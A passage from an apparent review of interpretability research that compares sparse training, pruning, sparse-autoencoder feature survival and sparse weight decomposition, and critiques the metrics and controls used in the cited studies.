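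Counting edges can make a circuit look simpler when its computation has not changed much. In a dense network, ten nodes in one layer and ten in the next have 100 connections. Removing 90% of these at random leaves about 10 connections but still 20 nodes to interpret. The 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues reported is in edges, so part of it may come from having fewer weights. Drori's replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, which suggests that sparse training can do more than remove edges.

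Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity limit lets a network organise its computation around that limit, while pruning afterwards removes weights from a computation that developed in a dense network. The β-LASSO experiment fits this idea, since the network's connections became local during training. But the image classifier and the language models differ in architecture, data and task, so testing the explanation would require training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start.

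### Features after pruning

Pruning also changes which features a sparse autoencoder finds. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on three language models before and after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction and one from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Gemma 2 2B with 30% of its weights removed, 79% of features survived pruning with Wanda, but only 21% survived pruning by weight size alone.

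Rare features survived pruning better than common ones. After the smallest 30% of weights were removed from Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to damage common features because they depend on weights that many features share.

The choice of random seed may also explain why features appeared to survive mild pruning. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features, far less than the share that typically survived mild pruning. The comparisons between dense and pruned models appear to have used the same seed for both autoencoders. If so, both started from the same directions, and units that were rarely active may have stayed close to those directions because they received few updates. Training the two autoencoders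 from different seeds would test this.

Features that survived pruning were no more important to the model's output than those that did not. How well an autoencoder reconstructed the activations was also a poor guide to whether the model still worked. An existing autoencoder for Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variance unexplained before pruning and only 2.4% after the pruning method Wanda had removed half the weights. But the model's perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens it is choosing between, had risen from 64 to about 34,000, which meant it could barely predict text.

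Borobia and colleagues examined only a layer near the middle of each model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) found that middle layers are much more sensitive to pruning than early or late ones, with every pruning method tested. Removing fewer weights from the sensitive layers, at the same average sparsity, preserved the autoencoders better and improved the model's predictions.

### Rewriting a trained model with sparse weights

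*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a trained model sparse by training it further under a sparsity constraint on its attention, rather than by removing weights one by one. On two language tasks, the most important attention heads in the sparse version of GPT-2 overlapped by about 40–50% with those in the original. The paper concludes that sparse training partly reorganises the computation rather than only deleting weak connections. Given Sheng and Fu's results, this conclusion depends on how the comparison handles ties and on how much overlap would occur by chance. Two random sets of 10 heads from the 144 in the smallest GPT-2 would overlap by about 7% on average.

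Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead replace a trained weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For activations h, they minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²,

while limiting the total number of non-zero entries in A and B. Each inner coordinate becomes a new unit. It reads a few inputs through A, combines them into a single number, and writes that number to a few outputs through B. One unit is therefore a bottleneck of one dimension, but the matrix has many of them side by side.

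Yan and colleagues tested sparse decomposition on one matrix at a time in GPT-2 and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared it with methods that train a replacement for part of the model, in cases where the modified models predicted text equally well. Sparse decomposition needed less than 1% as much data, and its circuits reached the same performance with fewer edges and usually fewer units.

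As a control, a GPT-2 matrix was factored exactly into two dense matrices. Circuits using these dense factors needed more edges, so adding an inner layer was not enough to reduce the number of edges. But each unit in a dense factorisation connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so it has 3,840 edges by construction. The control confirms that sparse factors reduce edges, but a count of units would be better evidence of a simpler computation.

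Errors accumulated when sparse decompositions replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2, giving a loss of 3.90. Adjusting only the non-zero values lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained with sparse weights from the start. The decomposition used 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model, but the first figure excludes GPT-2's original training text.

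The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on two tasks. On two others, removing the circuits found in the sparse-trained model barely affected its performance or improved it, while the decomposed model's circuits remained necessary. However, only about 68% of the sparse-trained model's weights were zero, and it had no limit on activations, so it was much less restricted than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. The comparison doesn't show how decomposition would perform against those models.
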